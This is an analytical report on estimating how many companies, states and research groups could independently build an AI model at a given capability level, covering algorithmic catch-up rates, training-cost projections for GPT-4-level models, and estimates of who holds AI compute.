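# Estimating how many actors could independently build an AI model of a given capability

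## What is counted, and what the count is for

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that has trained a capable model can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or publish them for anyone to download. This choice raises the question of who would get an equivalent model anyway if the weights stayed private, and when. The developer cannot answer this by testing its own model, so researchers estimate how many companies, states and research groups could build such a model themselves, and how quickly that number grows.

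The *counterfactual contribution* of an open release is the difference between what happens with the release and what would have happened without it, including both benefits and harms. If a dozen other organisations could train an equal model within months and one of them would publish it, the release only makes such a model available sooner. The contribution is much larger if nobody else could train an equal model for three years, because nearly everything people do with the model in that time then depends on the release.

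Risk analysts mostly apply the idea to harms, under the name marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, defines this as how much a release raises risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to its gpt-oss models in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) judged their marginal risk small, citing both their absolute capability and how they compared with open-weight models already available. It added that a series of such releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any single step looking large.

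This comparison is hard to carry out. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a release that only replicates cheap and accessible capabilities adds little risk, yet most current evaluations do not systematically measure models against such a baseline. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, notes that analysts often struggle to establish a shared baseline at all. Models that anyone can already download are easy to include in the baseline, but models that other actors could build next year are harder to account for. Estimating how many actors could build them helps with this second group.

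A total alone can still mislead, because it also matters which actors are in the count. Commey (2026) argues in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that withholding a model delays only the actors who lack another route to a comparable one. A state agency may be able to steal weights or switch to a foreign release, while the volunteers who maintain security software often can do neither.

### The terms

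An *actor* is any company, state body, research group or other organisation that decides on its own whether to build or release a model. Two laboratories in the same company count as one actor if the same managers decide for both.

A *capability level* is a stated standard of performance that a new model must reach. The standard can be a named model ("at least as good as GPT-4") or a test score, though neither is perfect. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) distinguish a model's performance, which researchers can measure directly (for instance, by its error in predicting text), from its capabilities, the problems it can solve in the world. Capabilities are harder to quantify and may emerge abruptly. Commey similarly points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for another in finding software vulnerabilities but a poor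 one in carrying out a whole intrusion. A count at "the level of model M" therefore needs a note on what M is supposed to be good for.

*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). According to Pilz and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-4 was the first training run to pass 10^25 FLOP. Chips vary in speed, so analysts convert them into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of future AI development, divides a chip's rated processing performance by the H100's, which is about 15,800 on the scale used there. A chip rated at 7,900 therefore counts as half an H100.

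The two units are related by how long the chips run. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second in a number format common in training. If a developer gets 40% of that, which is a reasonable assumption, 10,000 H100s need about 29 days to perform 10^25 operations. The world's *compute stock*, the AI chips in use at a given date, is far larger than 10,000 H100s. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reports a January 2026 estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation. The world therefore has enough chips to train a model at GPT-4's scale, and the number of actors who could do so depends on who can get enough of them together.

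An *open-weight release* means publishing a model's weights, also called its parameters, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The release may omit the training data and code. Zhang places it on a spectrum that runs from systems a company uses only internally, through paid access over the internet, to public download. He draws the important line at public download, after which the developer can no longer update its filters, revoke access or shut the system down.

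### Four routes to a model

An actor can train a model of its own design from scratch, starting from random weights. It can replicate a published design, also starting from random weights but following another developer's paper or code. It can distil a stronger model by training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. Or it can further train weights that someone else has released.

An actor makes an *independent build* when it reaches the capability level without using the weights or outputs of another actor's model at that level. Training from scratch qualifies, and so does replication, because an actor following a published paper still has to do the work of building the model. Distilling or modifying a model already at that level does not qualify. Theft and leaks are not among these four routes, because they increase the number of actors that have a model without changing the number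 that can build one.

Drawing the line there avoids double counting. Suppose thirty companies each adapt the same published model and sell the result. A tally that treats them as builders shows thirty sources of the capability, when all thirty depend on one developer's decision to publish. Distillers are harder to classify. Keeping the weights private does not stop them as long as the developer sells access to the model's outputs, so they belong in an answer to "who gets it anyway". But the developer can at least partly restrict that access, so a careful estimate lists them separately.

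Small changes in definition change the total a lot. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread after 2020, counts a model as a replication only if it starts from random weights, has an identical architecture, and achieves benchmark results within 2% of the original. Two years after GPT-3's publication, only one explicit attempt, Meta's OPT-175B, had met this test. The study also identified nine other models of GPT-3's kind that developers had produced before OPT-175B by making modest changes to known methods. A looser test that includes them raises the count from one to ten, though this is a count of models, and one actor can make several. The looser test is better for a release decision, because a user who wants an equivalent model does not care whether its architecture is identical.

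South Korea's government had to decide the same question with money at stake. In 2025 its science ministry picked five teams from fifteen candidates to build a national AI model, and in January 2026 it eliminated two, as reported in The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). NC AI had performed poorly. Naver Cloud had scored well, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule*, but its model used a vision encoder (the part that turns images into data) with weights from Qwen, an open model by the Chinese company Alibaba. The ministry held that a team must reset such weights and train them from scratch. A looser rule would have left four teams instead of three.

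Naver Cloud replied that it could swap in its own encoder at any time. If that is true, the company belongs in a count of able builders regardless of the ministry's decision, which concerned what Naver Cloud had done rather than what it could do. The European Union uses a different test for its AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies another developer's general-purpose model becomes a provider in its own right only if the modification takes more than one-third of the original training compute. That rule allocates legal duties and would be a poor guide to independence, since a company that passes the threshold still started from another developer's weights.

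### Five counts that people confuse

The question "How many actors could build this model?" has at least five answers, each usually smaller than the last. A hypothetical model M needs 6,000 H100-equivalents for about three months and a total budget of $60 million.

| Actors that... | Invented number |
|---|---|
| could pay for the project | 120 |
| could also get the chips | 45 |
| also have the skill | 14 |
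| have in fact built a model at M's level | 6 |
| would publish its weights | 2 |

The *builder count*, written N(t) for the number at time t, is the third of these figures, 14. The 120 are the actors with enough money, of whatever ability, and the 6 are those that have already completed such a project.

The count drops from 120 to 45 because of access to hardware, which differs from ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes the compute that developers use from the compute they own. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, but many of these machines serve remote customers, so their location does not show who uses them. Skill accounts for the next drop. Pilz and colleagues warn that a large stock of compute does not guarantee a powerful model, because training at scale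 is a hard engineering problem. Money and skill can partly substitute for each other, since a richer actor can afford failed runs that a poorer one would need better engineers to avoid.

The step from 14 to 6 is different because the other eight could also build the model. They may see no profit in building a model they can rent, or may not have noticed that it is worth building. Rethink Priorities concluded that DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power for a model like GPT-3, but had not built one sooner because they didn't realize how useful it would be. A list of finished models therefore understates how many actors could build one. It also misses any model that its builder keeps secret.

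The last step depends on intentions, and GPT-2 shows how much they can matter. OpenAI withheld the largest version of this language model in February 2019 because it feared misuse. Six months later, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups who had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of that size. Hugging Face, for example, had decided against it. Then a group at Brown University released one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that two master's students with no experience in language modelling had replicated the model for about $50,000 of cloud computing, and argued that an "overwhelming number of interested parties" could do the same. A student at the Technical University of Munich had also replicated the model but chose not to publish it, according to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*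 (2019), the report that accompanied OpenAI's release of the full model later that year.

For months, then, several actors had built the model but the public had no copy, until one group with a different view of publication released one. The GPT-3 record looks similar, since developers made none of the nine models that preceded OPT-175B widely available. A release decision therefore needs two of the five figures, the number of actors able to build the model and the number willing to publish it. A release saves the 14 able builders only time and money, since they could make the model themselves. Everyone else can get the model once either of the two willing publishers releases it.

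The Brown case also shows that the steps do not nest perfectly. Google gave the students free computing power, so a count that began with actors able to pay might have left them out.

### A fixed level and the frontier

All five figures are for one capability level at one date. How they change over time depends on whether that level is held fixed. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of more efficient training. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more actors can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given budget buys more performance over time, which helps the biggest spenders too.

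They work through an example with three kinds of actor: large investors in compute, secondary actors such as smaller AI companies, and individuals or academics with little compute. At the start, nobody can train a model with "Capability X". As efficiency improves, the large investors become able to train one first, then the secondary actors, and finally the individuals and academics. By then, the large investors have models well beyond X.

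The number of actors able to reach X therefore grows as costs fall, but the number able to reach the *frontier*, the most capable models at a given date, may stay flat or shrink. The example assumes that each actor's spending stays constant. When Pilz and colleagues drop that assumption, the leaders pull further ahead, because they have raised their spending faster than others and increasingly keep their technical advances to themselves. A ceiling on useful performance would have the opposite effect, because followers could catch up once the leaders reached it. In the invented case, the builder count for model M might rise from 14 to 40 in two years while the number of actors able to match the best model of the day falls from four to three.

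The Korean project aimed for a model with about 95% of the performance of the world's top systems, a target that rises as those systems improve. Second Vice Science Minister Ryu Je-myung said in Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks* that few Korean companies had been trying to build their own models a year earlier. By October 2026, three teams were competing for the last two places. But Ryu also said that the gap with the top systems had widened since April, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The government has since planned a separate frontier programme, with 4.7 trillion won in next year's budget proposal, of which 3.85 trillion is for chips. The programme is due to start in March 2027, according to Lee (2026) in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*.

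Claims that dozens of organisations can build "these models" and that only a handful can may both be right, if the first refers to last year's capability level and the second to today's frontier. For a release decision, the count should be of actors who could match the model under consideration, with that capability level held fixed over time. If that model is the most capable in the world, this count equals the frontier count on the day of the decision, and is possibly one. The two counts then differ as the frontier advances.

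## How fast the cost of a fixed capability falls

The number of actors able to reach a fixed capability level grows mainly because reaching it gets cheaper. In 2017, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, according to Pilz and colleagues, a fall of nearly fourfold a year. For language models, estimates of the yearly fall in training compute alone range from about threefold to sixtyfold. If the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level has fallen threefold a year since March 2023, the training run will cost a few hundred thousand dollars at the end of 2026, compared with a few hundred dollars if it has fallen twentyfold a year.

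### From dollars to operations to performance

Pilz and colleagues describe training as two conversions. A developer spends i dollars on computing and gets b operations, and the price of hardware determines how many. The b operations then produce a model with performance p, and the quality of the training methods determines how good it is:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b)

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = f_a(f_h(i)), which they shorten to p = f_c(i). They call f_c "compute investment efficiency", the performance that a given sum of money buys. Each year a dollar buys more operations and the same number of operations produces a better model, so f_c(i) rises for any sum i.

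The access effect is the decrease in the i needed to reach a fixed p, and the performance effect is the increase in the p achievable with a fixed i.

The model leaves open how fast either conversion improves. The usual simplification is to assume a steady yearly factor for each, h for hardware and a for algorithms. The sum needed after t years is then

i(t) = i(0) / (h × a)^t

The *catch-up rate*, a, is the factor by which the training compute needed for a fixed capability level falls each year. With h at 1.4 and a at 3, the cost falls 4.2-fold a year, so matching a $60 million training run costs about $3.4 million two years later.

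Analysts broadly agree on h. Pilz and colleagues cite operations per dollar doubling roughly every two years, or 1.4x a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses 1.3x, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives an average of about 1.5x over six decades. Chips have also gained up to tenfold from switching to less precise number formats, but developers can repeat that switch only a limited number of times. Over four years, using 1.5x instead of 1.3x changes the answer by less than a factor of two, while the choice of a can change it by a factor of thousands.

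### Estimates of the catch-up rate

Researchers can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they usually infer it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that they estimate how much models should have improved from extra compute alone, then attribute the rest of the improvement to algorithms. That remainder also includes gains from better training data.

An early study, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), directly measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012. By 2019 it took 44 times less. The requirement had halved every 16 months, a catch-up rate of about 1.7x a year.

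The figure of 3x a year for language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores on predicting standard texts, and started from a scaling law, a formula that links a model's prediction error L to its number of parameters N and the amount of training text D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

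E is the error that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants to fit. They then replaced N and D with "effective" values that grow exponentially with the year of publication. A 2023 model of a given size counts as a larger model from earlier years, and fitting the formula to the data shows how much larger. They found that the compute needed for a given error had halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 estimate of 2x to 6x.

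This estimate is now mainly of historical interest. It ends in 2023 and covers only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, developers have gained a lot from later training phases, especially from teaching models to reason at length before they answer.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combines 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, so that old and new models can be compared. Most benchmarks cannot cover both, because weak models all fail a hard test and strong models all pass an easy one. On the combined scale, each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. A model's expected score on a benchmark rises with C − D along an S-shaped curve, from near 0% to near 100%. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, uses the same method with different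 units.

To get a catch-up rate from this scale, they assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k × log F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b represents the quality of the methods. The estimate of k uses families of models that Meta trained in several sizes with the same methods, because only compute changes within a family. The average value of k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

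The estimate depends heavily on k, which is estimated from twelve models in three families. The first two Llama generations give 5x and 4x. The third, Llama 3.1, gives 20x because its larger versions gained less from their extra compute, so more of the general improvement counts as better methods under the formula. Across the three families, the range including statistical error is 1x to 50x. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 figure but found no good reason to drop it.

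On the same scale, leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year. An actor whose training compute stayed constant would have gained about 0.3 units a year from better methods, which is the performance effect. Such an actor would keep surpassing older frontier models but fall further behind the current frontier each year.

A much higher estimate of the catch-up rate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation. It combines Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it takes the models that reached that level with less training compute than any earlier model had, and fits a line through them. The slope shows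 how fast the compute requirement fell. A weighted average of the slopes is about 60x a year, and the median is 16x.

Some of these lines run through only two or three models, and one implies a 30,000-fold fall per year. The author expected 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x. Ho and colleagues had tried nearly the same method in an appendix to their 2025 paper and called it unreliable for lack of data. It gave a median of 10x and a range from 2x to 400x. The MIRI author replied that their main method has the same weakness because it rests on twelve Llama models.

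A 2026 Epoch AI newsletter article reviews all these estimates and settles on about 10x a year for all of training, with an 80% interval from 2x to 50x. Its author says this guess might change from day to day.

| Estimate | Data | Method | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 231 language models, 2012–2023 | scaling law with a time trend, pre-training only | 3x (1.8x–6.3x) |
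| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 179 models, 38 benchmarks | capability score less the effect of compute | 6x (1x–50x) |
| MIRI post, 2025 | models from 2023–2025 | cheapest run at each score | 16x–60x; author expects 20x (2x–200x) |
| Epoch AI article, 2026 | earlier estimates | judgement | 10x (2x–50x) |

Policy papers now quote nearly the whole range of estimates. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives 3x to 60x. It warns that rules that apply above a training-compute threshold would stop working if a dangerous model needed only a single consumer graphics card.

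### The dispute over the high figures

Critics of the 60x figure first suspected that a few outlier models had inflated it. Many in the field believe that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 made up for weak methods with very large amounts of compute. If an inefficient model is the first to reach a capability level, the next model to reach it looks unusually efficient. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached Grok 3's bracket about a week later with far less estimated compute, a difference that a week of research cannot plausibly explain. Without Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, the MIRI analysis gives 44x for the weighted average and 16x for the median. The two models therefore inflate the average somewhat, but they do not explain why the estimates are so much higher than 3x.

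Benchmark contamination is harder to dismiss. Test questions leak into training data over time, and developers increasingly train their models for the kinds of task that popular benchmarks contain. A small model from 2025 may therefore match a large one from 2023 on a benchmark but perform worse in real use. The MIRI author accepted this as an important limitation but did not correct for it. The Epoch AI article treats it as a reason for only slightly more scepticism, since models can apply some of what they learn to new tasks.

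A different problem is that a model trained to reason at length uses more compute each time it answers, so some of the apparent saving in training has only shifted to running the model. The author replied that reasoning is a real improvement in method, and that running costs are small for the uses that worry people most; one study produced working cyberattack code for about $24 per success. That reply is reasonable for a criminal who needs one working attack, but less convincing for a company that wants to serve millions of customers, because its running costs determine whether the smaller model is a substitute at all.

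The third confounder is distillation that developers do not report. Ho and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude distilled models, but public information often does not show which models are distilled. The MIRI estimate does not exclude them, because followers will use existing models to train new ones. That is the right choice for estimating who will get a capability by any route. But independent builds exclude distilled models, so for them the MIRI rate is too fast by an unknown amount.

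The measured rate can depend heavily on which developers are included. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses a dataset of 809 language models from late 2022 to early 2025 to track the smallest training run that reached a score of 15% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, after correcting for guessing. The size of this run fell 50-fold among ten major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Spread over the 26 months from January 2023, when a model first passed this score, these declines are about 6x and 60x a year.

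One dataset can therefore produce nearly the whole range of disputed estimates, depending on whose models are included. Small developers may be very good at reaching a given capability with little compute. More probably, many of their lowest-compute models rely on other developers' outputs or are closely tailored to the test. Compute estimates for small models also contain errors, and a method based on the run with the least compute will select the estimates that are too low.

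The critics and the author disagree less than the headline figures suggest. One critic, given the same index, forecast that the requirement for a high score would fall about 13-fold in the next year, but warned that this would overstate real progress. The author agreed that 3x was too low and that 60x was not a firm number.

Other evidence suggests lower rates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of the price of reaching a fixed score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. After removing 1.3x a year for cheaper hardware, the study attributes about 3x a year of the price decline among open-weight models to algorithms. These prices are for running a model, not training one, but running costs would probably fall faster than 3x a year if training runs were shrinking 60-fold a year. The Epoch AI article directly compares GPT-3, from 2020, with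 OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025. The newer model used about as much training compute but scores far higher on a test of general knowledge, which implies a rate of 2x to 5x a year.

Even the moderate figures may be too high. Most statistical estimates assume that all developers have equally good methods at any one time, which is false. If the developers with the best methods also tend to use the most compute, the calculation can attribute the effect of one to the other. According to the Epoch AI article, the researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could make the growth rate in an earlier paper by the article's author as much as nine times slower.

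### Better data and larger runs

How many actors benefit from a saving depends on its source. Anyone can use a published technique, but a private dataset helps only those with access to it, and some methods work only on huge clusters.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that model designs changed little between 2022 and 2024, and that most of the gain came from replacing raw web text with filtered, targeted and artificially generated data. He sees some exceptions since then, including reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) and new designs from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han tested this by varying the training recipe and the dataset separately. They used recipes ranging from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, and datasets ranging from a 2019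 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) to the carefully filtered web collections of 2025. Most of the improvement appeared to come from the data, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on model design mattered little.

The best public collections of training data are free to download, so small developers get this part of the gain within months, but they don't get the part that comes from private data as quickly. The Epoch AI article mentions one supplier of training data with revenue above $1 billion, and says OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on practice tasks for their models. A follower without that money gets only part of the yearly saving.

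Scale may restrict access further. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find which inventions explain the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 study implies for 2012 to 2023 (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). They removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than tenfold, and adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold.

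Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one, which takes larger runs, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the run. They extended this trend to 1.3×10^22 FLOP, a typical size for notable models in 2023 but far below the largest runs. Combined with the other gains, this gave a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data account for 88% of that total on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that developers with small budgets have seen algorithmic gains closer in size to the gains from cheaper hardware.

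*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports a similar pattern. Three improvements that work at any scale together reduced the compute needed to train a small copy of GPT-2 by a factor of 3.5, while published estimates of the gain from the Transformer in large runs range from 10- to 50-fold.

The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. None of the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues went much above 10^18 FLOP, so their figures for large runs are extrapolated over several orders of magnitude. They also did not test better data or reasoning training, which probably drove much of the progress since 2023. If they are right, though, the catch-up rate for a fixed capability level should slow as the level ages, because the required run gets smaller each year and the most powerful inventions save less compute in smaller runs.

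Developers also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute at any one time. Mertens and colleagues estimate that the most efficient major developer is about 60 times as efficient as a typical small one, while DeepSeek is 2.3 times as efficient. Even within one company, some models use compute 40 times as efficiently as others. The training run that reaches a given capability with the least compute therefore shows what the developer best at reaching it could do on a good attempt, but the builder count also includes actors who would need many times more compute.

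By contrast, they attribute 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier to the amount of compute. Efficient methods help followers match older models much more than they help anyone take the lead.

### GPT-4's level at the end of 2026

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) quotes this figure with a 90% interval that spans about a factor of five. For each rate, let a be the factor by which the required compute falls per year. December 2026 is 3.75 years after March 2023, so matching GPT-4 then would take 2.1×10^25 / a^3.75 FLOP.

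This can be converted into dollars using *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024). The paper puts the cost of GPT-4's final training run at $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run. It also uses a growth rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude (1.38x) a year for the operations each dollar of hardware provides. At that rate, each operation becomes 3.4 times cheaper over 3.75 years.

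| Catch-up rate | Reduction in compute | Compute needed, December 2026 | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 62-fold | 3×10^23 FLOP | $190,000 |
| 6x | 830-fold | 3×10^22 FLOP | $14,000 |
| 20x | 76,000-fold | 3×10^20 FLOP | $160 |

Cottier and colleagues found that costs were about twice as high on average when calculated from cloud companies' prices, so an actor that rents its chips would pay nearly $400,000 for the run in the first row. A direct calculation gives a similar answer. At 40% of an H100's peak speed, that run takes about 240,000 chip-hours, which cost $480,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. All these figures assume that prices keep following hardware progress, and a chip shortage would raise prices.

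The three rows can be checked against existing models. Josephson reports that the final training run of DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At 40% of peak speed, that is about 4×10^24 FLOP. At the 3x rate, matching the original GPT-4 at that date would take 3×10^24 FLOP, which is roughly what DeepSeek-V3 used. Since DeepSeek-V3 is generally considered stronger than the original GPT-4, the true rate up to then was probably somewhat higher than 3x.

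The fall seems to have continued, based on the MIRI data. GPT-4 scores 21.5 on the MIRI index, and the compute needed to score 20 fell 8.6-fold a year up to July 2025, which would bring the requirement to about 1.4×10^23 FLOP. Judged by test scores, someone had therefore probably beaten the first row's figure well over a year before December 2026. The objections about contamination, reasoning and distillation all apply to this trend, and an independent builder who wanted GPT-4's full breadth would need more compute.

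The 20x row looks implausible. Under that projection, a developer could match GPT-4 with about a seventh of the 1.9×10^21 FLOP that OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. By a common rule of thumb (20 tokens of training text for each parameter), a run of that size suits a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and 30 billion tokens. So small a model seems unlikely to hold the range of facts that GPT-4 can recall, however good the text. Among the major developers that Mertens and colleagues studied, the smallest run to reach even 15% on MMLU-Pro took about 2.5×10^21 FLOP, nine times the projected compute. Models had already passed that score before GPT-4 came out.

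The MIRI author did not propose this projection. The 20x was an expectation for a single year, averaged over many capability levels, but the projection compounds it for nearly four. This is a problem because part of the early saving at any level comes from removing waste in the first model to reach it, which can happen only once. As the training run shrinks, it also approaches the scale at which Gundlach and colleagues could find less than a hundredfold gain in eleven years, whereas the 20x row requires a 76,000-fold gain in less than four. Epoch AI's central guess of 10x has the same problem, because it gives about 4×10^21 FLOP, only twice GPT-2's compute.

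High rates are therefore credible for a year or two after a capability level first appears, but much less credible over longer periods. For a projection of three or four years, a rate of 3x to 6x is easier to defend. Even 6x is a strong assumption, because the 6x row implies a GPT-4 equivalent trained with about a tenth of GPT-3's compute.

### What the price of the final run leaves out

The dollar figures so far cover only one successful training run. Before that run, a developer runs experiments, abandons some attempts and tests the results. Cottier and colleagues estimated from the records of several projects that development as a whole takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of the final run. For GPT-4, they estimated a hardware cost of $90 million for development, compared with $40 million for the final run, including energy.

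Staff add to these costs. In the four projects examined closely, research and engineering staff accounted for 29% to 49% of the total cost, counting company shares as pay. Energy accounted for only 2% to 6%, and hardware for 47% to 64%. If hardware's share of GPT-4's total cost was in that range, the total was between $140 million and $190 million, roughly four times the figure for the final run. This estimate excludes the cost of buying data and the cost of the buildings that house the computers.

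Newer figures need the same care. At the assumed $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek-V3's final run cost about $5.6 million, while Llama 3.1 405B's, at 30.84 million H100 hours, cost about $62 million. The difference is real, but if DeepSeek's experiments and failures fell within the usual range, the computing for its whole project cost between $7 million and $22 million, excluding salaries.

These other costs do not fall at the catch-up rate. Cottier and colleagues use a median of $330,000 a year for one full-time researcher or engineer, including shares and taxes. At that rate, a team of ten costs $3.3 million for one year, 17 times the cost of the final run in the 3x row and more than 200 times the cost in the 6x row. Salaries are lower in many places, and a small team may manage with less time. Still, once the computing costs less than the people, further progress in algorithms adds few new builders,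 because an actor that could not afford the project with $190,000 of computing will rarely be able to afford it with $14,000.

By contrast, the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew by 2.4x a year from 2016. Cottier and colleagues calculated that on this trend the largest would cost more than $1 billion by the start of 2027. An actor that has to buy its own hardware needs even more money. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the value that the training run used up. A developer that can rent a cluster for three months avoids most of that expense, so access to rented chips can matter as much as the price per operation.

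## Who holds enough computing power

A developer that can pay for a training run also needs enough chips to finish it in a reasonable time. The number of chips follows from the training compute:

chips = C / (s × u × T)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, s is the peak speed of one chip in operations per second, and T is the length of the run in seconds. Utilisation, u, is the share of peak speed that a chip reaches in practice. It stays well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or other chips.

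Training GPT-4 took 2.1×10^25 FLOP. An H100 running at 40% of its peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second performs about 3.1×10^21 FLOP in 90 days, so matching GPT-4's total in that time would take about 6,800 H100s.

A developer that can wait 180 days needs 3,400 H100s. One that reaches 30% utilisation instead of 40% needs 9,100. The H100 is about twice as fast with shorter, 8-bit numbers, at 1,979 trillion operations a second according to Epoch AI, so training entirely in 8-bit would halve the number of chips needed if utilisation did not fall.

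Matching GPT-4 now takes far fewer than 6,800 H100s. Even at the slow catch-up rate of 3x a year, a follower at the end of 2026 needs about 110 H100s for 90 days. Getting that many chips is hardly an obstacle for anyone with the skill to use them. The 6,800 figure is more useful for a better model that needs as much compute today as GPT-4 did when it was trained. A model that needs 25 times as much takes about 170,000 H100s.

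### How Epoch AI counts chips

Chip makers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from their revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, it splits each quarter's AI computing revenue among chip models using the company's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by an estimated average price. These estimates can be checked against figures from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold, outside China, 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell. Epoch AI's method gives 4.3 million Hopper chips and 2.5 million Blackwell chips.

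Estimates of other companies' computing power use different methods. Google designs its own chips and buys them through Broadcom, so the estimate for Google starts from Broadcom's revenue and the likely cost of making a chip. Amazon has disclosed a total for one of its chip models, and the figures for Huawei come from outside analysts.

The January 2026 estimate of over 15 million H100-equivalents used Nvidia's revenue up to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales up to the end of 2025 at about 20 million, though some of these chips had not yet been installed. If chips take three months to enter service, about 16 million were running at the end of the year, and if they take six months, about 12 million were. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that computing capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that pace, total sales would pass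 50 million by the end of 2026.

To estimate who owns the chips, Epoch AI starts from Nvidia's statements that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. It uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them and checks the result against what each company spends on equipment and buildings. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI chips, publishes the electrical capacity of its data centres, which Epoch AI uses to estimate how many chips it has.

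Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total.

Ownership does not show who trains models, however. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much computing power five leading American developers use for research, training and serving customers:

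| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

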